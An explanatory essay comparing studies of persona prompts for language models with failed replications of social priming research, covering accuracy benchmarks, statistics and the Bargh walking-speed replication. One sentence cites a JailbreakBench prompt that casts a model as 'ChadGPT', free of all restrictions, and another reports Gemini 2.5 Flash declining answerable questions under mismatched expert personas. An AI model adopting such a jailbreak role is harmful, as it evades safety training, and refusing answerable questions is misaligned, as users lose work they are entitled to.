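# Why studies of persona prompts disagree, and what failed replications of priming research teach about them

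## Persona prompts, priming experiments and the question they share

A persona prompt gives a language model an identity, role or character before giving it a task, as in "You are a physics professor." Users most often write such prompts hoping that a model in the role of an expert will make fewer mistakes. Researchers have tested this repeatedly since 2023, and their results conflict.

Psychologists had already tried something similar on people. In *The relation between perception and behavior*, Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg (1998) reported that people who had thought about professors answered more trivia questions correctly. Even the wording of such experiments resembles persona prompts. When O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Registered Replication Report*, participants read "Imagine that you are a typical university professor" and then wrote about themselves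 in that role for five minutes. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) sent language models the words "Imagine you are a", followed by one of 162 roles, including "professor". The two literatures are worth comparing because the 1998 finding belongs to social priming, a line of research whose best-known results mostly failed when other laboratories repeated them.

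Assigning roles to models spread soon after the release of ChatGPT. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular Reddit post from June 2023 that recommended "Act as a {role}". Model developers gave similar advice. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, including "You are a world-class Python developer".

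The companies have promised different things from role prompting. Anthropic listed "enhanced accuracy" first among the reasons for it on an earlier documentation page. In its current guide, *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic promises that a role will focus the model's "behavior and tone". OpenAI's *Prompting* guide likewise groups role with tone. However, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had moved role definitions back to the top of the prompt structure it recommends for GPT-5.5.

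### A persona prompt and its baseline

To measure a persona's effect, an experimenter needs a baseline, which is the same model doing the same task with no persona prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to four families of models. The two prompts below follow the wording they used for three of those families, but the question is invented.

| Part of the prompt | With persona | Baseline |
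|---|---|---|
| Identity | You are a professor. | (nothing) |
| Task | The following is a multiple choice question (with answers). | Same |
| Format | Reply with only the option number. | Same |
| Question | Which of these is a unit of power? 1. joule 2. watt 3. newton 4. pascal | Same |

The identity line goes into the system message, text that a chat model receives before the user's message. Everything else stays constant, so a systematic difference in the answers should come from that line.

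In practice, a baseline can already contain a persona. Basil and colleagues ran their tests with a standard system prompt that calls the model "a very intelligent assistant", so they compared their expert personas with a mildly flattering identity rather than with no identity. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, note that the template of one Qwen2.5 model contains a default system prompt introducing the model as a helpful assistant. Zheng and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models, and their "no role" condition left out the system message, so it may have included that default.

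Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, addressed this problem with two baselines. One had no persona. The other used 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" to measure how much a model's answers change when only the phrasing changes. A persona has a distinctive effect only if it changes the answers more than those paraphrases do. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found earlier papers with no persona-free baseline, so readers cannot tell whether the persona helped at all.

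### What people use personas for

An expert persona assigns the model expertise in a field, as in "You are an expert in biology", to make its answers more accurate. According to Basil and colleagues, the usual rationale is that the persona is statistically associated with approaches that are more likely to produce correct answers. Expert personas range from a label to a long paragraph, and Hu and colleagues tested each of theirs at three lengths. Their shortest mathematics version is "You are a mathematician." The longest runs to about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) and includes instructions to double-check every arithmetic operation and look out for sign errors. A prompt like this combines an identity with working instructions, so comparing it with the baseline cannot separate their effects.

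Other personas assign a character or trait to change how a model behaves. Hu and colleagues tested a critic, a safety monitor, a "helpful" persona and a "compliant" one, along with eight expert personas. Researchers may measure tone, or the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Users also assign personas to get around a model's safety training. One prompt in JailbreakBench, a collection of attacks on such training, instructs the model to play "ChadGPT", a character free of all restrictions.

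Social scientists use personas differently, to make a model answer as a member of some demographic group would. They use the simulated answers to pilot surveys, replicate experiments and populate social simulations, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* The wording of the prompts varies a good deal between papers. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, sampled 47 papers and identified nine common types of prompt. A researcher can write "You are a Hispanic woman" or "Think of a Hispanic woman", or stage a short interview in which the respondent states her gender. The researcher can also just hint at the group with a name like "Ms. Hernandez".

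The dispute over whether persona prompts work is about expert roles and behavioural characters. Personas are also used to simulate survey respondents from particular demographic groups, but there success means resembling real respondents rather than answering correctly or refusing a dangerous request. Demographic simulation is relevant to the dispute only as evidence about wording, because its researchers have varied the phrasing of personas unusually carefully.

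### How researchers express an effect

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, usually with known answers. GPQA Diamond, for instance, contains 198 multiple-choice questions at doctoral level in biology, physics and chemistry. The experimenter sends each question to the model with the prompt being tested. A program extracts the chosen option from the reply and compares it with the answer key. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Random guessing has an expected accuracy of 25% when each question has four options and 10% when it has ten.

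The same model can answer the same question differently each time, because the software normally picks each word at random, using probabilities that the model computes. Luz de Araujo and colleagues switched this randomness off. Basil and colleagues left it on and asked every question 25 times, which on GPQA Diamond gave them 4,950 answers per prompt and model, but to only 198 different questions.

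A persona's effect on accuracy is the model's accuracy with the persona minus its accuracy without it, in percentage points. Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly without a persona and 144 with one. Accuracy rises from 70% to 72%, an effect of two points. The relative rise is almost 3%, so "percent" and "points" are not interchangeable. Some papers report the two-point effect as a risk difference of 0.02. The four extra correct answers are a net figure, so the persona might have corrected 14 wrong answers and made 10 right answers wrong.

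Psychologists more often use Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose one group averages 16.5 correct answers on a 30-item trivia test and another averages 15, with a standard deviation of 5 for individual scores. Then d = 1.5 / 5 = 0.3. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the better group beats about 62% of the other group. Researchers can use d to compare tests with different scales, but it depends on how much scores vary. With a standard deviation of 10, the same gap of 1.5 answers would give a d of 0.15.

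Persona researchers also use d, particularly when a judge grades open-ended answers on a scale. Dividing an accuracy gain by the standard deviation of single right-or-wrong answers converts it into d. That standard deviation is about 0.46 when accuracy is around 70%, so a gain of two percentage points corresponds to a d of roughly 0.04.

### From word recognition to trivia scores

In psychology, priming is the effect of exposure to one stimulus on the response to a later one. In semantic priming, its best-understood form, people recognise a word such as "doctor" faster after seeing "nurse" than after an unrelated word such as "cat". According to the standard account, memory links related concepts, so reading one word partly activates the concepts linked to it, and the reader then needs less further stimulation to recognise the words for them. Semantic priming is well established, and experimenters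 have reproduced it across languages.

Social priming is a bolder claim: that incidental exposure to an idea changes a person's later behaviour without the person intending it. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from semantic priming by outcome. Semantic priming concerns how readily a concept comes to mind, and social priming adds the claim that this readiness affects what people do.

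O'Donnell and colleagues retrace how psychologists moved in stages from studying judgments of other people to studying trivia scores. In the 1970s, experimenters showed people words such as "reckless" and "stubborn" and then asked them to judge an ambiguous person. In 1996, another team had participants unscramble words associated with old age and secretly timed their walk to the elevator. Two years later, participants thought about professors and then answered trivia questions. Each stage put more distance between the prime and the measured outcome, and the solid evidence for the early effects does not establish the later ones. A trivia score depends on what a person knows, and thinking about professors does not add to that knowledge. Any effect would have to come from people making better use of what they already know. Advocates of expert personas need a similar assumption about models.

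Participants in the professor experiment were told that the writing task and the trivia test were unrelated projects, whereas a persona prompt is an explicit instruction in the same text as the question.

### Replication and disagreement

A close replication repeats a study with methods as near as possible to the original, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea with a meaningfully different method. A close replication of the professor study uses the same writing task followed by the same kind of trivia test, while a conceptual one might prime "intelligence" with a word puzzle and measure performance on logic problems. According to Mac Giolla and colleagues, close replications are for checking the credibility of a single finding, and conceptual replications are for showing whether a phenomenon extends to analogous settings. When a conceptual replication fails, a defender of the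 original study can always attribute the failure to the change in method.

A close replication of a persona study would need the same prompt, model version, questions, settings and scoring rule. Published papers often give too little detail to make this possible. Of the 21 papers that Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed, 15 tested only OpenAI models, often identified simply as "ChatGPT" or "GPT-3.5". Most persona studies are therefore conceptual replications of one another at best, with different roles, models and tests.

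Some researchers report that a persona raises accuracy or makes a model refuse more harmful requests, while others find no change or a decrease. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, describe the existing conclusions as mixed, and so do Hu and colleagues.

Priming researchers faced the same uncertainty. When one experiment finds an effect and the next does not, the effect may depend on a condition that nobody measured (a hidden moderator), or it may never have existed. Studies of persona prompts may disagree for several reasons at once. Sampling error alone can produce a difference of a few points when a benchmark has only a few hundred questions. The wording of the persona may matter, including details irrelevant to the task, such as a name. Models respond differently to system messages. Tasks differ too, and a role that suits medical advice may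 do nothing for factual recall. Scoring methods also differ. An answer key measures only whether the chosen option is right, while an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) may give credit for an expert tone. Analysts also decide how to count refusals and unreadable replies, and which of many personas to feature. Finally, researchers and journals may publish the gains but not the null results.

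If the studies disagree because they used different models or tasks, two opposite findings can both be correct, and a user needs to know which conditions apply. If they disagree because of chance and selective reporting, the reported gains should shrink when someone closely repeats the experiments on new questions.

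## Expert personas and accuracy: the claims and the replications

The first experiments on expert personas, in 2023, produced impressive results, but most later tests of accuracy found small gains or none. The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because some of the early work measured something other than accuracy, and some used problems on which any prompt that made the model write out its reasoning would have helped.

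### Expert descriptions with GPT-4 as the judge

*ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had a model write a new persona for every request. The researchers showed GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, three requests, each paired with a description of a suitable expert. GPT-3.5 then wrote a similar description for each of 52,000 other requests and answered each request both with and without its description in front. The researchers drew 500 requests at random and had GPT-4 compare the two answers, shuffling their order to avoid bias. GPT-4 rated the expert version better 48.5% of the time and the plain version better 23% of the time. The rest were presumably ties.

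That is a preference of about two to one, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Nobody checked the answers against a key, and many requests of this kind have no single correct answer. For instance, one of the three examples asks for a descriptive phrase for an eclipse.

The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108 with no persona. Xu and colleagues took the extra length as a possible sign of thoroughness, but if GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, length alone could explain part of the preference. They also tried a fixed sentence telling the model to imagine it was an expert in the relevant field. Those answers averaged 109 words, so the extra length came from the detailed descriptions rather than the word "expert".

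Those descriptions contained much more than an identity. For the request "Describe the structure of an atom", GPT-3.5 wrote a persona of well over 100 words about a physicist, which mentioned the nucleus, protons, neutrons, electrons in shells, and the electromagnetic and nuclear forces. The expert answer ended with those forces, which the plain answer left out. The persona had in effect supplied an outline, and a model that drafts an outline first may write a fuller answer even if the outline doesn't mention a physicist.

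### Role-play and written reasoning

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, tested GPT-3.5 on twelve sets of reasoning problems and scored its answers against a key. Their persona prompt was a short staged conversation. In the arithmetic version, the user casts the model as an excellent mathematics teacher and plays one of its students. The model's reply accepts the role and promises to explain the concepts correctly, and then the user asks the actual question. The researchers had chosen the reply beforehand by sampling several and keeping the most "immersive" one.

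Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems with five options each. It rose from 23.8% to 84.2% on Last Letter, where the model has to join the final letters of several names, so that "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian" becomes "sann".

Chain-of-thought prompting was already known to produce gains like these. In 2022, researchers had found that models solved more problems when they wrote out intermediate steps, and that the sentence "Let's think step by step" was often enough to make them do so. Kong and colleagues tested that sentence too, and recorded whether GPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning on each test without any special prompt. The table sorts their twelve tests by the gain from role-play, in percentage points. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

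| Test | No role | Role-play | Gain | "Step by step" | Reasons in writing unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Letter | 23.8 | 84.2 | +60.4 | 53.2 | No |
| Coin Flip | 55.2 | 89.4 | +34.2 | 98.8 | No |
| Shuffled Objects | 38.7 | 67.7 | +29.0 | 73.5 | No |
| AQuA | 53.5 | 63.8 | +10.3 | 53.9 | Yes |
| SVAMP | 75.3 | 83.8 | +8.5 | 76.3 | Yes |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.5 | 77.2 | +2.7 | 68.8 | Yes |
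| AddSub | 88.6 | 91.1 | +2.5 | 86.6 | Yes |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 78.2 | +2.2 | 79.6 | Yes |
| Date Understanding | 67.8 | 69.9 | +2.1 | 65.9 | Yes |
| StrategyQA | 66.0 | 67.0 | +1.0 | 65.8 | Yes |
| SingleEq | 98.2 | 98.0 | −0.2 | 96.9 | Yes |
| MultiArith | 97.3 | 97.0 | −0.3 | 95.0 | Yes |

The three largest gains, which average 41 points, were all on tests where GPT-3.5 normally answered without showing its working. The average gain on the other nine tests was about 3 points. With no role, GPT-3.5 answered the example with the four names "saznln". When given the role of a teacher, it listed each name with its last letter and then joined the letters. On Coin Flip and Shuffled Objects, the plain instruction to think step by step did better than the role. The role did better on Last Letter, by 31 points, but that prompt also spelled out the procedure by telling the model that it was teaching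 students to make a word from last letters.

Kong and colleagues call role-play an implicit trigger for chain-of-thought reasoning. They say it also improves the reasoning where the model already writes it out, and their best evidence for this comes from AQuA and SVAMP. On AQuA, which has 254 questions, the gain is 26 more correct answers. That gain depends a good deal on the prompt's wording. They tried four versions of the teacher prompt on AQuA itself. The best scored 63.8%, while the simplest, "From now on, you are a math teacher" with a request to answer the question, scored 57.1%.

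They also varied the role while keeping the staged conversation. The mathematician role scored 60.2% on AQuA, and the police officer and farmer roles each scored 59.8%, a difference of one question. All three scored higher than the model with no role. A "careless student" scored 51.6% and a "math rookie" 45.3%, so the model evidently responded to roles that implied bad mathematics. But the police officer role also gained six points, so most of the mathematician role's gain can't come from mathematical expertise.

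If a prompt helps by triggering written reasoning, its benefit should fade once models reason in writing by default. By 2024, even directly telling models to reason seemed to have stopped helping. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) added "Let's think step by step" to 750 tasks for six models and found an average change in accuracy of 0%. GPT-4o's replies grew from an average of 531 characters to 931, but its accuracy barely changed. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that developers have trained recent models to reason this way without the instruction.

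The large gains probably depended as much on the use of a few artificial puzzles as on the age of the model. The sentence made no significant difference for GPT-3.5 either when Vaugrante and colleagues tested it on everyday reasoning, arithmetic and science questions, none of which resembled Last Letter. In the 2023 results above, "step by step" also did little for GPT-3.5 on ordinary questions, and it lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA by almost six points.

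### 162 roles and a reversed conclusion

The study most often cited against these claims originally supported them. In *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*, Zheng, Pei and Jurgens (2023) reported that adding a social role consistently improved accuracy, by at least 20% over a control prompt. They tested 162 roles on 2,457 questions from MMLU, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The three models they used were small even then, and the largest had 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

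In October 2024 Zheng and colleagues published a final version with a new title and the opposite conclusion. It tests the same 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions with four families of models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 at around 70 billion parameters. None of the roles did significantly better than no role. Only one model, Flan-T5-XXL, appears in both versions, and some of the prompts and the set of questions also changed, so we can't tell from the two versions which change reversed the result.

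An average over 162 roles could hide a few that help, or a role that helps with some questions and hurts with others. Zheng and colleagues therefore measured accuracy with the best role picked for each question, and it rose significantly. But this method picks the role after seeing which ones led to the right answer, so the result is only an upper limit on what choosing a role for each question could achieve.

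They then tried choosing roles without looking at the answers. One method picked the role whose prompt most resembled the question. Another used a small classifier, trained on some of the questions, to predict the best role for the rest. In the first version of the study, they also asked Llama 2 to choose its own role before answering. In the final version, the automatic choices often did no better than a role picked at random. Someone writing a prompt therefore can't get the theoretical gain from the right role, because nobody can tell in advance which role that is.

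The prompts required the option number alone, so the model could not write out its reasoning. If a role helps mainly by getting the model to write out its steps, this format would have hidden the benefit. The null result is good evidence that a one-line role does not improve a model's immediate choice among options, but it provides little evidence about longer problems.

### The 2024 replication of ExpertPrompting

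Vaugrante and colleagues suspected that research on language models was heading for a replication crisis like psychology's, and they tested five published findings about prompts. These concerned ExpertPrompting, "step by step", emotional appeals such as "This is very important to my career", repeating the question, and a reported tendency of models to give worse answers to users who seem uneducated.

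Many benchmark questions contain errors, so the researchers picked 150 error-free tasks by hand from each of five benchmarks, 750 in all. The benchmarks covered common sense, arithmetic, science, questions that need several steps of inference, and puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The six models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two sizes of Llama 3, all with randomness switched off. A program extracted each final answer. When its matching rules could not classify an answer, GPT-4o compared it with the answer key, and the researchers double-checked classifications by hand.

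With ExpertPrompting, accuracy rose by an average of 1 point. A chi-squared test, which compares the counts of right and wrong answers in the two conditions, gave χ² = 1.57 and p = .21. If the expert prompt had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in five. The improvement was therefore not significant, and Vaugrante and colleagues concluded that they could not replicate the original finding. With 4,500 answers in each condition, the result is strong evidence against a gain of ten points on tasks like these, but it can't exclude a gain of two.

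Among their other tests, only repeating the question produced a significant gain, and only in the Llama 3 models. The 2025 journal version has a blunter title, *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability*.

Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that their replication of ExpertPrompting was conceptual, and it departs from the original in at least three ways. It used tasks with known solutions, whereas Xu and colleagues collected open-ended answers. It measured accuracy instead of GPT-4's preference. (Vaugrante and colleagues describe the original as a test of GPT-4's responses, but GPT-3.5 wrote the responses and GPT-4 judged them.) It also used a different kind of persona. The original physicist had a profession and a list of relevant topics, while the sample persona in the replication names no occupation or field. It begins "You simplify complicated ideas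 into something easy to understand" and goes on to praise the model's common sense.

In the example they print, that persona comes before a question about fiddle players, and the answer depends on which state comes first alphabetically. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose Alaska over Alabama. An expert persona seems unlikely to help with such a question, and a test made up largely of similar questions could miss a benefit on other kinds. People had come to use ExpertPrompting as a general method for getting more answers right, which Xu and colleagues had never tested. The replication does undermine that use.

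Olea, Tucker and colleagues, in *Evaluating Persona Prompting for Question Answering Tasks*, measured both outcomes in one study. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write an expert persona for each question, much as Xu and colleagues had done, and then answer the question using that persona. On four multiple-choice sets, GPT-4's accuracy with the persona ranged from 2 points below the control to 1 point above it. On five sets of open-ended questions, a GPT-4 judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 for similarity to a reference answer, and the persona raised GPT-4's average score by 0.3 to 0.9.

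PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, appears in both halves. When GPT-4 could answer only yes, no or maybe, the expert persona moved accuracy from 80% to 81%. When it wrote a sentence or two, its average score rose from 8.36 to 8.66 with the persona. Each prompt received its own random sample, usually of about 200 questions, so any single difference this small is weak evidence. The pattern across the sets is stronger evidence that the same kind of persona can leave multiple-choice accuracy almost unchanged and still improve how a judge rates written answers.

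### Six models, 25 trials per question

Basil and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the simple claim that an expert persona makes factual answers more accurate. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. o3-mini and o4-mini are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

The questions were hard enough to leave room for improvement. On GPQA Diamond, people with a doctorate in the relevant field score about 65%, and skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access score 34%. The second benchmark was a set of 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. With 25 trials per question, each model gave 7,500 answers to this set under each prompt.

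Basil and colleagues used twelve prompts. One was the baseline, and eight cast the model as a "world-class expert" in a field, from physics to history. The other three implied ignorance by casting it as a layperson with no special training, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", or a four-year-old "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". The researchers could thus compare answers to a physics question from a physics expert, an expert in a neighbouring field such as mathematics, and an expert in an unrelated one such as economics.

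On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably beat the baseline on any model, and matching the expert to the subject made no difference. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona. Basil and colleagues also counted nine significant losses on MMLU-Pro.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception. All five expert personas tested on MMLU-Pro raised its accuracy. The engineering expert gained 8.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 3.3 to 14.8. All five gains were measured against the same baseline run, so they are not independent confirmations. Anything that lowered the baseline score, such as answers in a format the scoring program could not read, would have inflated all five. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain.

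Basil and colleagues say the exception may be a quirk of the model, and another of their results supports that caution. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, the only significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 9.8 points. Because a persona without expertise produced a larger gain than the engineer persona's 8.9 points, the engineer result does not prove that expertise helps.

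The personas that implied ignorance usually lowered accuracy. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler significantly lowered GPT-4o's. On MMLU-Pro, the toddler and the layperson both lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, a summary for managers from the researchers' own business school, describes the toddler as consistently harmful and the layperson's effect as varying by model. Accuracy would not have changed if the models had simply ignored the prompts, so they must have been responding to the personas, which matters for interpreting the null result.

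When given an expert persona from the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, typically citing a lack of relevant expertise. It could attempt the same questions under the baseline prompt. A user who writes "You are an economist" and then asks about chemistry may lose answers that the question alone would have produced.

Basil and colleagues also found that a persona could make results on single questions much better or much worse, while the average hardly changed. Someone who tries an expert prompt on three or four questions could easily conclude that it helps or that it does harm.

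Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that people at first assumed personas would really help, "but it matters less today". His view that personas have become less effective fits the declining benefit of "step by step" prompts, but the study didn't test it, since it included no models from 2023 for comparison.

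### A new positive claim in 2026

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, reported gains of up to 44 points from expert roles. They tested 20 models on seven benchmarks; the most capable model was GPT-4.1. They told each model that it was an expert mathematician, physician or similar, and asked it to use that expertise "to think step-by-step before answering". They placed the role before the question, after it, or on both sides. The two baselines were the bare question and the question with "Let's think step by step". By their count, the role prompt beat the better baseline in about two-thirds of the combinations of model and benchmark.

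The 44-point gain belongs to Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which went from 23.2% to 67.3% on AQuA, where guessing would score 20%. Yet under the same baseline prompt this model solved 85% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, and the smaller and older Gemma 2 9B scored 52% on AQuA. It is more likely that the scoring program misread Gemma 3's replies than that the model was guessing at algebra. When a reply lacked a phrase such as "The answer is", the program looked for anything that could pass as an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E, so it could have mistaken a letter in the working for the final choice.

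Another of their results suggests the same problem. Gemma 2 9B in the role of a poet scored 3.9% on AQuA, far below chance. Worse algebra alone would not lower the score that far, so most of the replies probably contained no answer that the program could find.

Khan and colleagues also report only the best role and placement for each model and test, but they tried each baseline only once. This favors the role prompts, yet the gains for the more capable models are still modest. Across the five OpenAI models and seven benchmarks, the median gain over the better baseline works out to 0.6 points. GPT-4o did worse with the selected role prompt than with the better baseline on four of the seven benchmarks. Khan and colleagues ran no significance tests on individual pairs and advise caution about single-digit gains on small test sets.

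Their most favourable evidence for using a role on its own comes from a smaller experiment without the step-by-step instruction. The role raised the accuracy of all six models tested on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. These figures also use the best role for each model, but a gain of about two points across six models deserves a proper replication.

The newest models in any of these accuracy tests date from 2025, and no comparable test of a 2026 frontier model has been found. Khan and colleagues left out reasoning models. Recent studies with newer models or better-designed personas addressed other questions. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), models including GPT-5 predicted the difficulty of exam questions in the persona of a weak, average or good student. The personas had mixed and mostly small effects. Xiao and colleagues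 compared four ways of introducing an expert role, including automatic retrieval of a suitable one, but an LLM judge rated the answers on six scales. The scale called accuracy records the judge's rating rather than agreement with an answer key.

### Which results contradict each other

| Study | Comparison | Outcome measure | Sample | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Detailed expert description, written for each request, against the bare request | GPT-4's preference | GPT-3.5; 500 requests | Expert preferred 48.5%, plain 23% |
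| Kong and colleagues | Staged role-play against the bare question | Accuracy | GPT-3.5; 12 tests | −0.3 to +60.4 points |
| Zheng and colleagues, final version | One-line role against no role | Accuracy, option number only | 4 model families; 162 roles; 2,410 questions | No role significantly better |
| Vaugrante and colleagues | Short description of an able helper against the plain task | Accuracy | 6 models; 750 tasks | +1 point, p = .21 |
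| Olea and colleagues | Expert description, written for each question, against test instructions | Accuracy; judge's score out of 10 | GPT-4; usually about 200 questions per set | −2 to +1 points; +0.3 to +0.9 in score |
| Basil and colleagues | "World-class expert" against the standard prompt | Accuracy over 25 trials | 6 models; 198 and 300 questions | No reliable gain, except on Gemini 2.0 Flash |
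| Khan and colleagues | Best expert role and placement against two baselines | Accuracy | 20 models; 7 tests | Up to +44 points; median +0.6 on OpenAI models |

The results of ExpertPrompting and its failed replication, the most familiar pairing, are compatible. A detailed persona can produce longer, fuller answers that GPT-4 rates higher, while a vaguer persona leaves accuracy on short tasks unchanged. Olea and colleagues found roughly this combination in a single study.

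The role-play study and the study of 162 roles also measured different things, since only the first allowed written reasoning. The results of Kong and colleagues and Vaugrante and colleagues can be compared more directly, because both teams used questions from CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA. Kong and colleagues found role-play gains of 2.7 points and 1 point on those two tests, which are quite compatible with the average gain of 1 point in Vaugrante and colleagues' replication.

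Some of the studies also really do contradict each other. The two versions of the study by Zheng and colleagues make opposite claims about the same roles and benchmark, and the researchers now stand by only the later one. Basil and colleagues dispute any general claim that expert personas raise accuracy on questions with a known answer. They therefore disagree with Khan and colleagues, and more mildly with Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who found that expert personas often helped or made no difference and only occasionally did harm. Hu and colleagues disagree with Basil and colleagues in the other direction, since they claim in their title that expert personas damage accuracy.

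The conflict with Khan and colleagues is sharpest for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which both teams tested. Basil and colleagues found no significant gain for either model. Khan and colleagues found gains of 7.9 and 9.5 points, but only on AQuA, the algebra test where GPT-3.5 had gained 10.3 points in the role of a teacher three years earlier. These results would be consistent if personas helped only with algebra word problems, but even that benefit might have little to do with expertise. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the role of a politician on AQuA, it scored 79.5%, slightly above the 78.7% it scored with its best expert role.

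## How the priming findings failed, and how far the persona case resembles them

Early studies of expert personas reported striking gains, but within about two years most results were small or null. Social priming research followed a similar course much more slowly, and psychologists argued over it throughout. Two of its best-known experiments, on walking speed and on professors, are documented well enough to trace from the first claim to the replications.

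### Walking speed

*Automaticity of Social Behavior* (Bargh, Chen and Burrows, 1996) described two experiments with 30 New York University students each. The students thought they were taking a language test. For each of 30 items, they made a four-word sentence out of five scrambled words. One version of the test contained words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle", "bingo" and "Florida", and the other had neutral words. The researchers left out words that referred to slowness, so a slower walk would have to come from the stereotype as a whole. When a student left, an assistant who seemed to be waiting for a professor used a hidden stopwatch to time the walk along 9.75 metres of corridor.

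Students who had read the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. The second experiment, an exact repeat, gave 8.20 and 7.23 seconds. Bargh and colleagues reported a t statistic for each experiment, which is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error. Assuming two groups of 15, t converts to Cohen's d as follows:

d = t × √(1/15 + 1/15)

The t values of 2.86 and 2.16 therefore give d = 1.04 and d = 0.79. With a d of 1.04, the average primed student walked more slowly than about 85% of the unprimed students, a surprisingly large effect for a few words in a grammar exercise. Bargh and colleagues also questioned 19 other students after the test. Only one had noticed a connection with old age, and the researchers concluded that the words influenced people without their awareness.

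*Behavioral Priming* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2012) repeated the experiment with 120 students in Brussels, timing the walk with hidden infrared sensors. The experimenters did not know the hypothesis, and each student took the test out of a sealed envelope. Primed students took 6.27 seconds on average and unprimed students 6.39. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of priming, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from 0.7 seconds faster to 0.5 seconds slower. This rules out the one-second slowdown reported in 1996, but not a much smaller one.

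For a second experiment, the Brussels team recruited ten new experimenters. In an hour-long briefing, the team told half of them to expect primed people to walk more slowly, and the other half to expect them to walk faster. Each experimenter's first "participant" was an actor who behaved as that experimenter had been told to expect. The experimenters then tested 50 real participants, knowing which ones had received the old-age words. They timed the walks with a stopwatch while the sensors also ran.

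| Experimenters expected primed people to be | Timed by | Primed (seconds) | Unprimed (seconds) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | Sensors | 6.95 | 6.52 | +0.43 |
| Slower | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 | +0.52 |
| Faster | Sensors | 6.07 | 6.01 | +0.06 |
| Faster | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 | −0.63 |

According to the sensors, the old-age words slowed people down only when the experimenter expected primed people to walk slowly. Expectations also biased the stopwatch times. Experimenters who expected primed people to walk faster recorded them as 0.63 seconds faster than the rest, while the sensors showed almost no difference. With only a stopwatch, Doyen and colleagues would have wrongly reported that the old-age words made people walk faster.

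The second experiment is weaker evidence than its neat pattern suggests. It had only five experimenters for each expectation, and its walking times varied much less than those in the first experiment, although the corridor and procedure were the same. Doyen and colleagues still thought that priming could affect walking speed, but only if the experimenter's behaviour suggested the same pace as the words, because primed people did not speed up for experimenters who expected them to walk faster.

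It is uncertain whether the experimenter's expectations explain the 1996 result. Bargh and colleagues reported that the experimenter who gave the test packed the tests in advance and picked packets at random, to avoid knowing which version each participant got. Doyen and colleagues were wrong to write that the original paper reported no such precaution, but they also found that a glance at the sheet was enough to reveal the version. Their first experiment is more damaging to the original claim, because it doesn't depend on any theory of what went wrong in the 1996 study.

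Bargh answered in a 2012 blog post, which he later took down. *Elderly Priming* (2026), a post on the Replication Index blog, reviews his objections. He objected that Doyen and colleagues had put an old-age word in all 30 items, which might have made people notice the theme and so cancelled an unconscious effect. But the 1996 paper lists 28 old-age words for its own 30-item test. Bargh also suggested that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness, although his team had never measured that association in its own students. In *Priming Effects Replicate Just Fine, Thanks* (2016), the statistician Andrew Gelman called this style of defence a "moving-target approach".

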